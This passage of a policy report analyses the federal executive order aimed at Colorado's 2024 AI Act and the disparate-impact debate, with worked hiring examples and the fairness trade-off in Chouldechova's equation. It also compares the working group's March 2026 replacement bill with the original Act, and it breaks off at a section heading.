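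In October 2025, seven weeks before the order, Colorado's two senators and four of its House members, all Democrats, asked NTIA to let the state keep the remainder. The Colorado Delegation (2025) put it at "over $332 million", about $74 million less than NTIA's figure, and did not explain the difference. NTIA's figure is the allocation minus the cost of deployment, and the delegation may have left out money that the state needed for other purposes. The order applied to funds "saved" by the new rules, which matches NTIA's figure more closely. By either figure, several hundred million dollars were at risk. The state wanted to spend the money on shared lines between towns, better mobile coverage, and protecting networks from wildfires and floods.

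The October letter also shows that Colorado did not yet have permission to spend this money. Other states did not have permission either. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that guidance for about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September NTIA said that some of the money would go to homes and businesses that the earlier bidding had missed, but that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

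Repealing the 2024 Act in March could therefore only have improved Colorado's chances of getting the money whenever NTIA decided what to do with it. That is a weaker incentive than the threat of losing a grant already received, though $400 million is a lot for a state that had just closed a $1 billion budget gap.

The main legal objection is that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and never mentioned AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the broadband statute "does not clearly allow" NTIA to attach conditions about state AI policy, and that the state attorneys general preparing to challenge the order had the better reading. The administration responds in the order, which instructs NTIA to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" endangers broadband construction and the AI services that need fast connections. Bullock found this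 hard to take seriously because it is difficult to see how a transparency rule for AI companies would stop broadband construction.

Even with a good argument, a state might have lost in court because the broadband statute limits court review. The statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Bullock explained that in suits brought under the statute, a court can essentially overturn an NTIA decision only if it resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could try to avoid that rule by arguing that NTIA had exceeded its powers, but courts accept such arguments only in narrow circumstances. The day after the signing, Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) reported that experts saw legal problems with the condition but that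 states weren't sure they would sue.

The order went further on funding than the Senate's failed moratorium, whose final version would have affected only states that chose to draw on new money. Under the order, a state could lose leftover money from its original allocation even if it had accepted no new money.

### Other federal grants

Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, meaning those it has some freedom to award or refuse. Agencies had to determine whether they could make these grants conditional on states not passing conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. Under that condition, Colorado could have kept its 2024 Act, but its attorney general would have had to promise not to enforce it.

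The sums could be much larger than the broadband money. Bullock noted that the federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. But agencies can't treat all grants alike, because each has its own statute, and some statutes give the agency far more freedom than others. Bullock expected most grants to be unaffected, because Congress had not meant any of them as a tool against state AI laws. Because the review had no deadline, he thought states might wait many months to learn which grants were at risk.

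### The two commissions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It had 90 days from the publication of the Commerce list, but that period never began because the list was not published.

The order cites no law that gives the FCC this power. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, had earlier said he was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act gave it that power. The objection is that the Act covers telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. Some supporters of preemption agree, including Lawrence Spiwak, who studied the case law and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" in a paper that Bullock quotes.

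This part of the order probably mattered less to Colorado than to California and New York, whose laws require reports about the models themselves. A federal standard might have displaced some of the documents that Colorado wanted developers to give deployers, but it seems less likely to have displaced the duty of reasonable care or a rejected applicant's right to an explanation.

The instruction to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, was aimed much more directly at Colorado. Trump gave the FTC, which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when that ban overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Suppose a lender's model accurately predicts that members of one group repay less often, and state law makes the lender adjust the predictions. The argument is that the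 lender is then giving its customers false information, which federal law prohibits, and that federal law prevails over state law.

Each step is open to challenge. Bullock argued that nothing in Colorado's Act dictated what a model must output. Even if the Act did push a company to change an output, federal law counts a practice as deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. A company can avoid misleading people by disclosing what it has done, and the Act required a good deal of such disclosure. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its deception power to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the agency had come close to the opposite position by suggesting that selling racially biased algorithms could itself break the federal ban.

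Bullock also asked who would defend Colorado's law if the FTC challenged it. The governor had wanted Congress to preempt the law, and Attorney General Weiser wanted it rewritten. If Weiser chose not to defend it, it wasn't clear that anyone else could.

The FTC also missed its deadline. Its spokesman told Axios in April that the statement would come out "very soon". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal still named Colorado's law in July, after the state had repealed it.

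### What Colorado's officials said that week

Attorney General Weiser opposed the order most forcefully. KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025) reported that he said Colorado would challenge it in court. He had already written to congressional leaders about the leaked draft on 25 November. He conceded that the 2024 Act had "much room for improvement", but said the federal government could not "coerce policy change through intimidation and the illegal withholding of funds".

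That threat to sue was difficult to carry out quickly because the order by itself took nothing from Colorado. Until NTIA published its condition or an agency refused a grant, the state would have struggled to show a court that it had been harmed. The missed deadlines thus left Colorado at risk of losing federal grants but gave Weiser little to sue over.

Senator Rodriguez, the Act's main sponsor, told Colorado Politics that the president's mention of his bill was "a feather in my cap, I guess" (*Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*). He questioned whether Trump could override state law and predicted lawsuits. He said states had always had to take the lead and couldn't wait for Washington "to do nothing". Representative Titone, the House sponsor, pointed out that an executive order is not a law. Although the president was calling for fewer duties, she was planning a 2026 bill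 to expand one of the Act's by making developers tell deployers more about how they had built and trained their systems.

Polis complained about Congress rather than Trump and did not defend the 2024 Act. Through a spokesperson, he said he was "very frustrated by the lack of action in Congress" and wanted a national law with consumer protections. "The longer Congress dithers, the more patchwork approach we will see," he added.

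The same article contains the most direct link from that week between the order and the working group. It reports that Polis was encouraged that the group was seeking consensus on a 2026 bill, both to avoid losing BEAD money and to find an approach that suited Colorado. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it does not make clear which aim mattered more. But within a day of the signing, the governor's office was apparently presenting the rewrite as a way to protect the broadband money. That could not have been part of the group's original purpose in October, before the threat existed.

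Jason Hopfer, who lobbied for a coalition of Colorado AI businesses, concluded from the order that the state needed "to defend a law that works, not one that doesn't". Kjersten Forseth, who lobbied for consumer and worker groups in the negotiations, thought the order had made developers feel "really emboldened" to resist accountability.

None of the officials proposed abandoning AI regulation. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported on 17 December that the state was going ahead with its own law and that its leaders wanted a consensus on changes unless Congress acted first. Two months later, Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026) reported that supporters of regulation in Colorado, California and Texas still backed their states' efforts. The article suggested that the threats would have more influence on legislators already aligned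 with the administration, few of whom held power in Denver.

### The White House framework of March 2026

Finally, Trump used the order to direct Sacks and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a legislative proposal for a uniform federal policy that would preempt conflicting state laws. This raised no legal difficulty, since any president can recommend a bill to Congress. But Bullock thought Congress was unlikely to pass it because the White House had already supported several preemption proposals that failed.

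The order required this proposal to leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The administration could add other topics later. The leaked draft had contained no exceptions. The exceptions in the final order limited only the proposal to Congress, as Bullock pointed out. Nothing in the order stopped the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

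The exception for government use might have preserved Colorado's rules for its own agencies, but no exception covered a law on how private employers, lenders and landlords use AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended leaving such laws out. It wanted a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Under that distinction, the 2024 Act contained both, since it required notices and explanations as well as care to prevent discrimination.

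The White House announced its framework on 20 March 2026, three days after the working group released its proposal. According to the law firm Proskauer, the framework followed the December order closely, covered child safety, privacy, copyright, liability protections and the preemption of state laws, and called on Congress to legislate by the end of the year. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It displaced no state law, and Republicans in Congress would have to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that could also attract Democratic support. Faegre Drinker's 1 April summary also covered a much more detailed draft bill, which would preempt conflicting state laws except those giving minors greater protection.

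Given the dates, the published framework could not have caused the March proposal. But the working group's members could already tell roughly what was coming from the December order. In it, the White House had announced that it would ask Congress to override state AI laws, and the list of exceptions did not include Colorado's rules for private businesses.

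## Whether preventing algorithmic discrimination forces false results

Trump gave no example of the "false results" alleged in the December order and did not explain how Colorado's law would cause them. The worry behind the claim is older than AI. If two groups really differ in something a model predicts correctly, a law against unequal outcomes might push a company to change the prediction.

### The case against disparate impact liability

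Trump had already attacked disparate impact law in general. On 23 April 2025 he signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an order that set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He argued that the threat of lawsuits "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing, and that employers therefore avoid tests that would match people to suitable jobs.

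Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, to reassess pending ones within 45 days and to review existing court settlements within 90 days. He also told the attorney general to consider whether state laws that impose disparate impact liability were overridden by federal law or had constitutional defects. So he had already told the Justice Department to look for legal objections to laws like Colorado's before he asked it to sue over state AI laws.

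On 10 December 2025, the day before Trump signed the AI order, the department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money without first seeking public comment, according to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate impact cases. But the underlying statutes did not change, so disparate impact remains illegal in employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and workers can still sue over it themselves.

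The best evidence for Trump's argument comes from two public bodies that did roughly what he described. In the 1980s the US Employment Service ran an aptitude test on which Black applicants scored much lower on average than white applicants. To remove the disparity, it converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own racial or ethnic group. A Black applicant with an average score for that group was placed at the 50th percentile, although the same score would have ranked at roughly the 16th percentile among white applicants. Congress banned the practice in 1991. The U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

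The other case involved a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did best, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) because the city had no strong basis for thinking it would lose such a lawsuit. In its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reasonably concluded from this case that fear of liability can push employers into race-based decisions even when the law does not require them.

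A company subject to Colorado's 2024 Act could have been in a similar position, since the Act didn't define "unlawful". The company might have thought it safest to adjust its software's outputs until the differences between groups disappeared.

### A hiring example with two remedies

Suppose the Denver retailer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and wants to shortlist 600 people. Its software uses a skills test to sort the applicants into three bands. Of the people in the top band, 80% would do the job well, compared with 50% in the middle band and 20% in the bottom band. Men and women do equally well on the test, with 300 of each in the top band, 400 in the middle and 300 at the bottom.

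The software also rejects anyone with a year-long gap in employment, which has nothing to do with how well they would work. This rule excludes 100 men and 400 women, in equal proportions across the bands, and leaves 270 men and 180 women in the top band. The software shortlists all of them and fills the other 150 places at random from the eligible people in the middle band, adding 90 men and 60 women.

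The retailer has now shortlisted 360 men and 240 women. The selection rates are 36% and 24%, and the ratio between them is 24/36, or 0.67.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such ratios in their guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 1978). They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. Four-fifths of 36% is 28.8%, so the retailer's 24% for women would count as evidence.

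The four-fifths ratio does not determine whether a hiring process is legal. An employer can justify a process that falls below it, and a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. But Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that many efforts to make models fair use the ratio as a measure of legal compliance. A developer who treats 0.8 as a legal limit has a reason to adjust a model's scores until the ratio reaches 0.8.

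Instead of adjusting scores, the retailer can delete the rule about employment gaps. The software then shortlists everyone in the top band, 300 men and 300 women. The ratio rises to 1, and the number of people on the shortlist who would do the job well rises from 435 to 480. Removing the disparity makes the results more accurate because the software was using an input that was correlated with sex but did not predict performance.

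Suppose instead there is no such rule and the disparity comes from the test. The test puts 400 men in the top band, 400 in the middle and 200 in the bottom. For women, the numbers are 200, 400 and 400. The scores mean the same thing for both sexes, so 80% of both the men and the women in the top band would do the job well. If the retailer shortlists the top band, it chooses 400 men and 200 women, so the ratio is 0.5, and the retailer has no irrelevant input to remove.

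The retailer could reach equal numbers by setting a lower cut-off for women. It would shortlist 300 of the 400 men in the top band, all 200 of the women there, and 100 women from the middle band. The shortlist would then contain 450 people who would do the job well, 30 fewer than before. To meet only the four-fifths guideline, the retailer would shortlist about 333 men and 267 women, including about 20 fewer good workers than in the original shortlist.

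| Hiring process | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio of selection rates | Would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal test results, with the gap rule | 360 | 240 | 0.67 | 435 |
| Equal test results, without the gap rule | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 480 |
| Unequal test results, one cut-off | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 480 |
| Unequal test results, separate cut-offs | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 450 |

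Separate cut-offs would also be disparate treatment. A hundred men would lose their places to women with lower scores because they were men. The 1991 ban covers such cut-offs.

Because these numbers are invented, they show only that removing a disparity can raise or lower accuracy, not which is more common in real hiring or lending software. Neither of Trump's orders cited any data on that, or any example of an AI system that had produced false results because of a discrimination law.

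### A mathematical limit on equal treatment by a score

Even an accurate score can treat two groups unequally in some respect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out an equation that explains why. The paper is about predicting crime, but the equation works for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In the example where men and women have different test results and the retailer uses one cut-off, the symbols mean the following:

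- p is the base rate, the share of a group who would do the job well. It is 0.56 for men and 0.44 for women.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of shortlisted people who would do the job well. It is 0.80 for both.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of good workers whom the software leaves off the shortlist. It misses 240 of 560 good male workers (0.43) and 280 of 440 good female workers (0.64).
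- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who would do the job badly but whom the software shortlists anyway. It is 80 of 440 men (0.18) and 40 of 560 women (0.07).

The equation gives 0.56/0.44 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.57 = 0.18 for men and 0.44/0.56 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.36 = 0.07 for women.

The term containing PPV is the same for both sexes, because a place on the shortlist is equally good evidence about a man or a woman. But the base rates differ, so the two error rates cannot both be equal across the sexes. Suppose the retailer found a better test for women that missed 43% of the good candidates, the same as for men. If PPV stayed at 0.80, the women's false positive rate would be 0.11, still below the men's 0.18. A perfect predictor would avoid the problem because it would make no errors in either group.

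A good female worker in this example is therefore more likely than a good male worker to be overlooked, although nothing is wrong with the scores. She could reasonably call this unfair, and the retailer could just as reasonably reply that equalising the error rates would make a place on the shortlist mean different things for men and women. No adjustment can satisfy both of them, so a company cannot remove every measurable difference.

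This happened with COMPAS, software that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The software's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and found support for both claims. Over two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so if the ratings predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, the error rates had to differ.

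The COMPAS data are old and come from criminal justice, so they cannot show how often hiring or lending software is biased. Their records of who reoffended also miss people who were never caught. If police watch one group more closely, the recorded difference between groups will be larger than the real one. Employers have a similar problem when they train software on supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors underrated women, the software will learn to underrate them too, and correcting for this would make its predictions more accurate.

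### What "false" can apply to

The December order used the phrases "false results" and "truthful outputs" without distinguishing between the kinds of output an AI system might produce, and the difference matters for the retailer.

The software's predictions would be false if it moved 100 women from the middle band to the top band and kept reporting that everyone there had an 80% chance of doing the job well. Only 70% of the women in the enlarged band would do the job well, so the software would be overstating their chances, and Trump's complaint would be accurate.

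A decision rule, such as a cut-off, is an instruction about what to do with a prediction. The retailer could shortlist women from the middle band without changing any score, knowing that these women had a 50% chance. That would be illegal and unfair to the men, but it would not make any prediction false. The Employment Service's percentiles are a harder case because each was correct as a ranking within a group but would have misled an employer who took it for a ranking among all applicants.

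The word "false" most naturally describes a factual statement by a chatbot. A law that made a company train its chatbot to misstate how many nurses are women would force false results. But the 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care covered only systems used in consequential decisions, so it would not have applied to an answer to a general question about nursing.

Outside hiring, companies often make predictions about people who aren't competing for a place. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gives the examples of estimating a home's value and a patient's risk of cancer. If a valuation tool underprices homes in Black neighbourhoods, its results are already false, and correcting them doesn't require lowering the estimate for anyone else's home.

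### What "unlawful" and "reasonable care" would have required

Under federal employment law, a disparate impact claim has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

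The retailer's gap rule should fail this test, because in the example it is unrelated to performance. The skills test should pass unless someone can find an equally good test with a smaller disparity. The law could not demand separate cut-offs as an alternative, because federal law forbids them. The 2024 Act covered only "unlawful" impacts, so it should have led to the same answers.

This fits the purpose of disparate impact law, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) as removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes the same point about software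 that scores résumés, writing that the legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

In practice, Trump's complaint has more basis in the law than this suggests. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should choose the less harmful of two procedures that are "substantially equally valid", which could mean accepting a small loss of accuracy. Agencies also will not usually ask an employer to validate each part of a hiring process if the process as a whole has no disparate impact. Validation means collecting evidence that a test measures or predicts performance, and it can be expensive. An employer can avoid some of that work by evening out its overall selection rates across groups. But this incentive comes from the federal guidelines and predates Colorado's law.

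The EEOC now wants to withdraw those guidelines. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency's agenda projected final action in November. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional and that common selection procedures should count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job. Under that standard, the retailer could probably defend its gap rule by arguing that people lose some of their skills after a year out of work. It would keep the rule and forgo the 45 extra good workers in the example. Weakening disparate impact law can therefore preserve inaccurate results as well as accurate ones.

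Colorado's duty of reasonable care could also have put some pressure on companies to alter scores. Suppose the retailer's annual check had found the ratio of 0.5 from the skills test. If the retailer concluded that this was algorithmic discrimination, it had to report itself to the attorney general. If it wrongly concluded that the disparity was lawful, it risked a claim that it had not taken reasonable care. It could have removed the disparity by quietly raising women's scores. Given what happened in New Haven, some companies might have done this.

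But a company that did so would have created a new violation. Raising scores because of sex is differential treatment, which the Act's definition also covered and federal law already prohibited in employment. The Act offered a safer course, because its presumption of reasonable care depended on testing, documentation and notices rather than equal numbers. The retailer could have checked whether its test predicted performance, looked for alternatives and recorded its reasons for keeping the test. New Haven discarded its exam without properly examining whether it was valid or whether there were better alternatives. The paperwork that businesses disliked might therefore have made hasty corrections less likely.

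The Act's effect on companies would have depended largely on how the attorney general enforced it. Treating every ratio below 0.8 as a failure of care would have given companies a strong reason to manipulate their scores, while accepting good evidence of job-relatedness would have given them a reason to improve their tests. Courts would also have had to decide how much justification made a disparity lawful. Colorado repealed the Act before anyone could enforce it. Nothing in the text made a company falsify an accurate prediction, so Trump's claim is wrong as a description of what the Act required, though it is plausible as a warning about what frightened companies might have done under crude enforcement.

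## What the working group proposed in March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the working group proposed removing the duty of reasonable care and every reference to algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), would have replaced the entire 2024 Act from 1 January 2027. Companies would have had to tell people when software helped make an important decision about them, and give them some way to respond if the decision went against them, but would no longer have had to look for bias in their systems.

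The group had 19 voting members, no legislators or lobbyists, and a professional facilitator, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025), though The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) counted 18 members. Only five had served on the earlier 26-member task force. In his October letter, Polis asked them for policies that would "mitigate bias, avoid ambiguity, facilitate innovation and economic growth" and match national standards. The draft they released is labeled "Kilo", the radio alphabet's word for the eleventh letter, which fits the members' account of working through 11 drafts in Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026).

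### Which systems the proposal covered

The March proposal replaced "artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. It defined ADMT as any technology that processes personal information and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition didn't mention AI, so a fixed formula for scoring prospective tenants could have counted.

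Most of the duties applied only to "covered ADMT", meaning ADMT that a business used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output had to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and had to affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the choice. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace* (2026), a law firm's summary, called this a higher bar than the 2024 Act's "substantial factor" test, under which an output only had to assist the decision and be capable of changing it.

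Suppose a retailer's manager reads every application, chooses a candidate, and then checks that the software's scores agree. The 2024 Act might well have applied, because the scores could have changed the manager's mind. Under the March proposal, the retailer could argue that the scores had not affected the decision. But most employers buy scoring software to avoid reading every application, and a score used that way would have met the test in either the Act or the proposal. The attorney general could have issued rules with examples and presumptions to settle the harder cases.

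The proposal removed legal services from the list of consequential decisions but otherwise covered the same areas as before. Its longer list of exceptions included fraud prevention, which addressed the banks' 2025 complaint about blocked card payments, and advertising. Under the advertising exception, the Denver retailer could have let software choose who saw its job advertisements without telling anybody, even though people who never see an advertisement miss out on the job just as rejected applicants do.

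The 2024 Act protected only Colorado residents, but the proposal also covered anyone whom a business assessed for an opportunity in Colorado, such as a Kansan applying for a job in Denver.

The definition of ADMT excluded tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for a human reader. This exclusion makes sense for a program that sorts applications by date, but it makes less sense for one that summarises résumés, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's best experience can hurt her as much as a low score.

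General-purpose chatbots would also have been exempt if nobody had contracted, marketed, configured or intended them for consequential decisions, and if their acceptable use policies forbade generating content for such decisions. Coltrain and Klamann wrote in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, a Denver Post report, that large language models such as ChatGPT would not be affected, but that is true only while both conditions hold. A company that built a résumé-ranking product on top of a language model would have been covered.

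The proposal was less clear about a manager who pasted 50 résumés into an ordinary chatbot, against the chatbot's use policy, and asked for the best five. The proposal did not specify whose intention counted. If only the chatbot company's did, the retailer would have owed the applicants nothing under the proposal. The 2024 Act did not have this gap, because its chatbot exclusion stopped applying once the chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

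The proposal set separate terms for several industries. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms would again count as compliant, except as employers. Health care remained on the list of consequential decisions, but the proposal exempted most providers except when they made employment decisions. Those providers would still have to give patients a general notice that they used such technology, and fuller disclosures if it helped decide who qualified for financial assistance. Banks would lose their conditional exemption, but lenders could combine the new notices with those that federal credit law already requires.

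### The duties, from sale to rejection

A developer had to tell each deployer the system's intended uses, its known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, and its known limitations and risks. The developer also had to provide instructions for using the system, monitoring it and reviewing its output, supply any information the deployer reasonably needed for its own notices, and report material updates within a reasonable time. It could withhold trade secrets if it told the deployer it was doing so. These duties did not apply if a deployer used the product for consequential decisions the developer had never sold, marketed or configured it for.

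The March proposal lightened these duties considerably by limiting them to what was "known." Under the 2024 Act, developers had to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination and explain how they had tested for them. The March proposal required neither. A developer that had never compared its software's results for men and women would have had no known bias between them to disclose, while a competitor that had tested more carefully might have had much more to report.

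Deployers would have to give "clear and conspicuous" notice that they used covered ADMT and explain how to find out more. They could do this with a prominent public notice or a link near the point where someone applied. The 2024 Act had required them to notify each person directly where they could, and to describe the system and its purpose.

If the decision went against someone, the deployer had 30 calendar days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. Decisions against someone included refusals and much worse terms than similar people received, such as a loan at a far higher rate. The person could then ask for the product's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data behind the decision. The 2024 Act had set no deadline in days. The working group added one but left out the Act's requirement that the deployer give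 the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision.

The proposal required the attorney general to set detailed rules for these explanations by 31 December 2026, with different rules for different sectors if necessary. The duties were to begin the next day, so companies might have had very little time to read the final rules.

Under the proposal, people could ask a deployer to correct factual errors in their personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They could also request "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act had required human review on appeal where it was "technically feasible". The 2024 test is usually better for the person appealing, because someone can nearly always reread a file, even when doing so is expensive.

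Although the proposal gave people a weaker claim to a human review, it defined what that review required, which the 2024 Act never did. The reviewer had to be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the relevant evidence, understand the software's purpose and limitations, and not simply defer to its output. These requirements made it harder for a company to pass off a token check as a review.

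Finally, developers and deployers both had to keep records showing their compliance for at least three years.

### Enforcement, and who pays for discrimination

Only the attorney general could enforce these duties. Before suing, the attorney general had to send the company a written notice and give it 90 days to cure the violation. A company that cured the violation and explained in writing how it had done so avoided civil penalties for it, but the attorney general could still seek a court order to prevent future violations. The right to cure did not protect companies that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. The draft required notice before any action alleging a violation, although Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, another law firm's summary, describes the waiting period as applying only to penalties.

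The proposal included no new private right of action and left existing laws in force, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, consumer protection law and product liability. A defendant could not defeat a claim under those laws by showing that it had complied with the new duties or had left the decision to software. A rejected job applicant could therefore still have sued for employment discrimination, as the 2024 Act also allowed.

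The liability rules, which had caused the August 2025 deal to fail, applied to these discrimination claims, not to the duty to send notices. A court would have divided responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. If it awarded an applicant $100,000 and found the retailer 70% at fault and the software company 30%, the retailer would owe her $70,000 and the software company $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could have collected the full sum from either. The difference matters most if the retailer is bankrupt, because she would then lose the $70,000 instead of collecting it from the software company. The working group left joint liability in place wherever existing law already allowed it.

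A developer would have been liable only if the deployer had used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and only if the product had materially influenced the decision. If a retailer had bought shift-planning software and used it to choose whom to hire, the retailer alone would have been liable.

To keep developers from undoing these rules by contract, the proposal voided indemnity clauses to the extent that they shifted the cost of a party's own violation of state anti-discrimination law. Without that limit, a large software company might make every customer promise to cover its legal costs, and a small business could hardly refuse. A developer that had supplied the required documentation could still enforce an indemnity clause against a customer who misused its product, and both sides could buy insurance. Other contract terms between them stayed valid.

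### The two texts compared

The table compares the March proposal with the official text of the 2024 Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

| Duty or rule | 2024 Act | March proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
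| Impact assessments and annual checks for discrimination | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Dropped |
| Public summary of high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Telling consumers they are dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with them | None | Dropped |
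| Developer's documentation | Foreseeable risks and bias testing | Known risks only | Narrowed |
| Notice before a decision | Direct to the person where possible | Link or public notice is enough | Narrowed |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons | Role of the software, within 30 days | Narrowed |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Narrowed |
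| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or opinions | Kept |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Three-year records of compliance | Impact assessments only | Developers and deployers | Added |
| Notice of updates to deployers | No separate duty | Within a reasonable time | Added |
| Right to cure | None | 90 days | Added |
| Division of fault and limits on indemnity | None | In discrimination cases | Added |

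The March proposal left out the small business exemption because it dropped all the duties the exemption covered. It also removed the presumption that businesses had taken reasonable care and the defence for violations they found and fixed themselves. Shook, Hardy & Bacon thought these losses mattered less than they seemed to, since companies need such defences less when their duties are clear-cut.

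### One rejected applicant under both texts

Suppose 500 people apply for a job at the Denver retailer, and the manager interviews only the 40 whom the scoring software ranks highest. An applicant ranked 430th is rejected because of her low rank, so both texts apply.

The 2024 Act would have required the retailer to tell her directly, before the decision, that it used the software, what the software was for and whom to contact. Under the March proposal, a link on the careers page, which she might not have clicked, could have been enough.

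The 2024 Act entitled the rejected applicant to the principal reasons for the decision, including how much the software had contributed to it and what data the software had used. The March proposal would have entitled her to learn within 30 days that the software had ranked her and that the ranking had kept her off the interview list. She could then have asked which product it was, who made it and where its data came from. In *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite*, Marr (2026) likewise told employers to expect to disclose the kinds of data their tools had considered.

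Her options would have depended on what went wrong. If the software had misread the dates on her résumé and recorded a year out of work that never happened, she could have had the dates corrected under either text. Under the March proposal, she could not have demanded a new score, but she could have asked for a person to review her application. The retailer might have replied that it could not afford to do this for 460 unsuccessful applicants. If it had agreed, the reviewer would have had to read her application, not just her rank.

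Now suppose the gap is real, because she spent a year caring for a child, and the software marks down everyone with a gap. Her data contains no error to correct. Under the 2024 Act, she should have learned from the statement of reasons that the gap counted against her, and she might have recognised that such a rule disadvantages women more than men. Under the March proposal, she might have learned only that the software used her "employment history", which she could have guessed. The attorney general's rules might have required more detail, but the draft did not guarantee it.

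She would not have learned under either text whether the software rejected more women than men. Under the 2024 Act, the retailer's impact assessment was not public, and only the attorney general could demand it. But the Act would have required someone to make the comparison. The software company had to explain how it had tested for bias, and the retailer had to assess the risk, check the results every year and report any algorithmic discrimination it found.

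The March proposal did not require anyone to check the gap rule beforehand. The retailer would still have broken the law if it could not justify the rule, and the software company might have shared the fault, so both had some reason to check. But the strength of that incentive depends on how likely someone is to sue, and an applicant who sees only her own rejection has little to base a lawsuit on.

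### What "unanimous" meant

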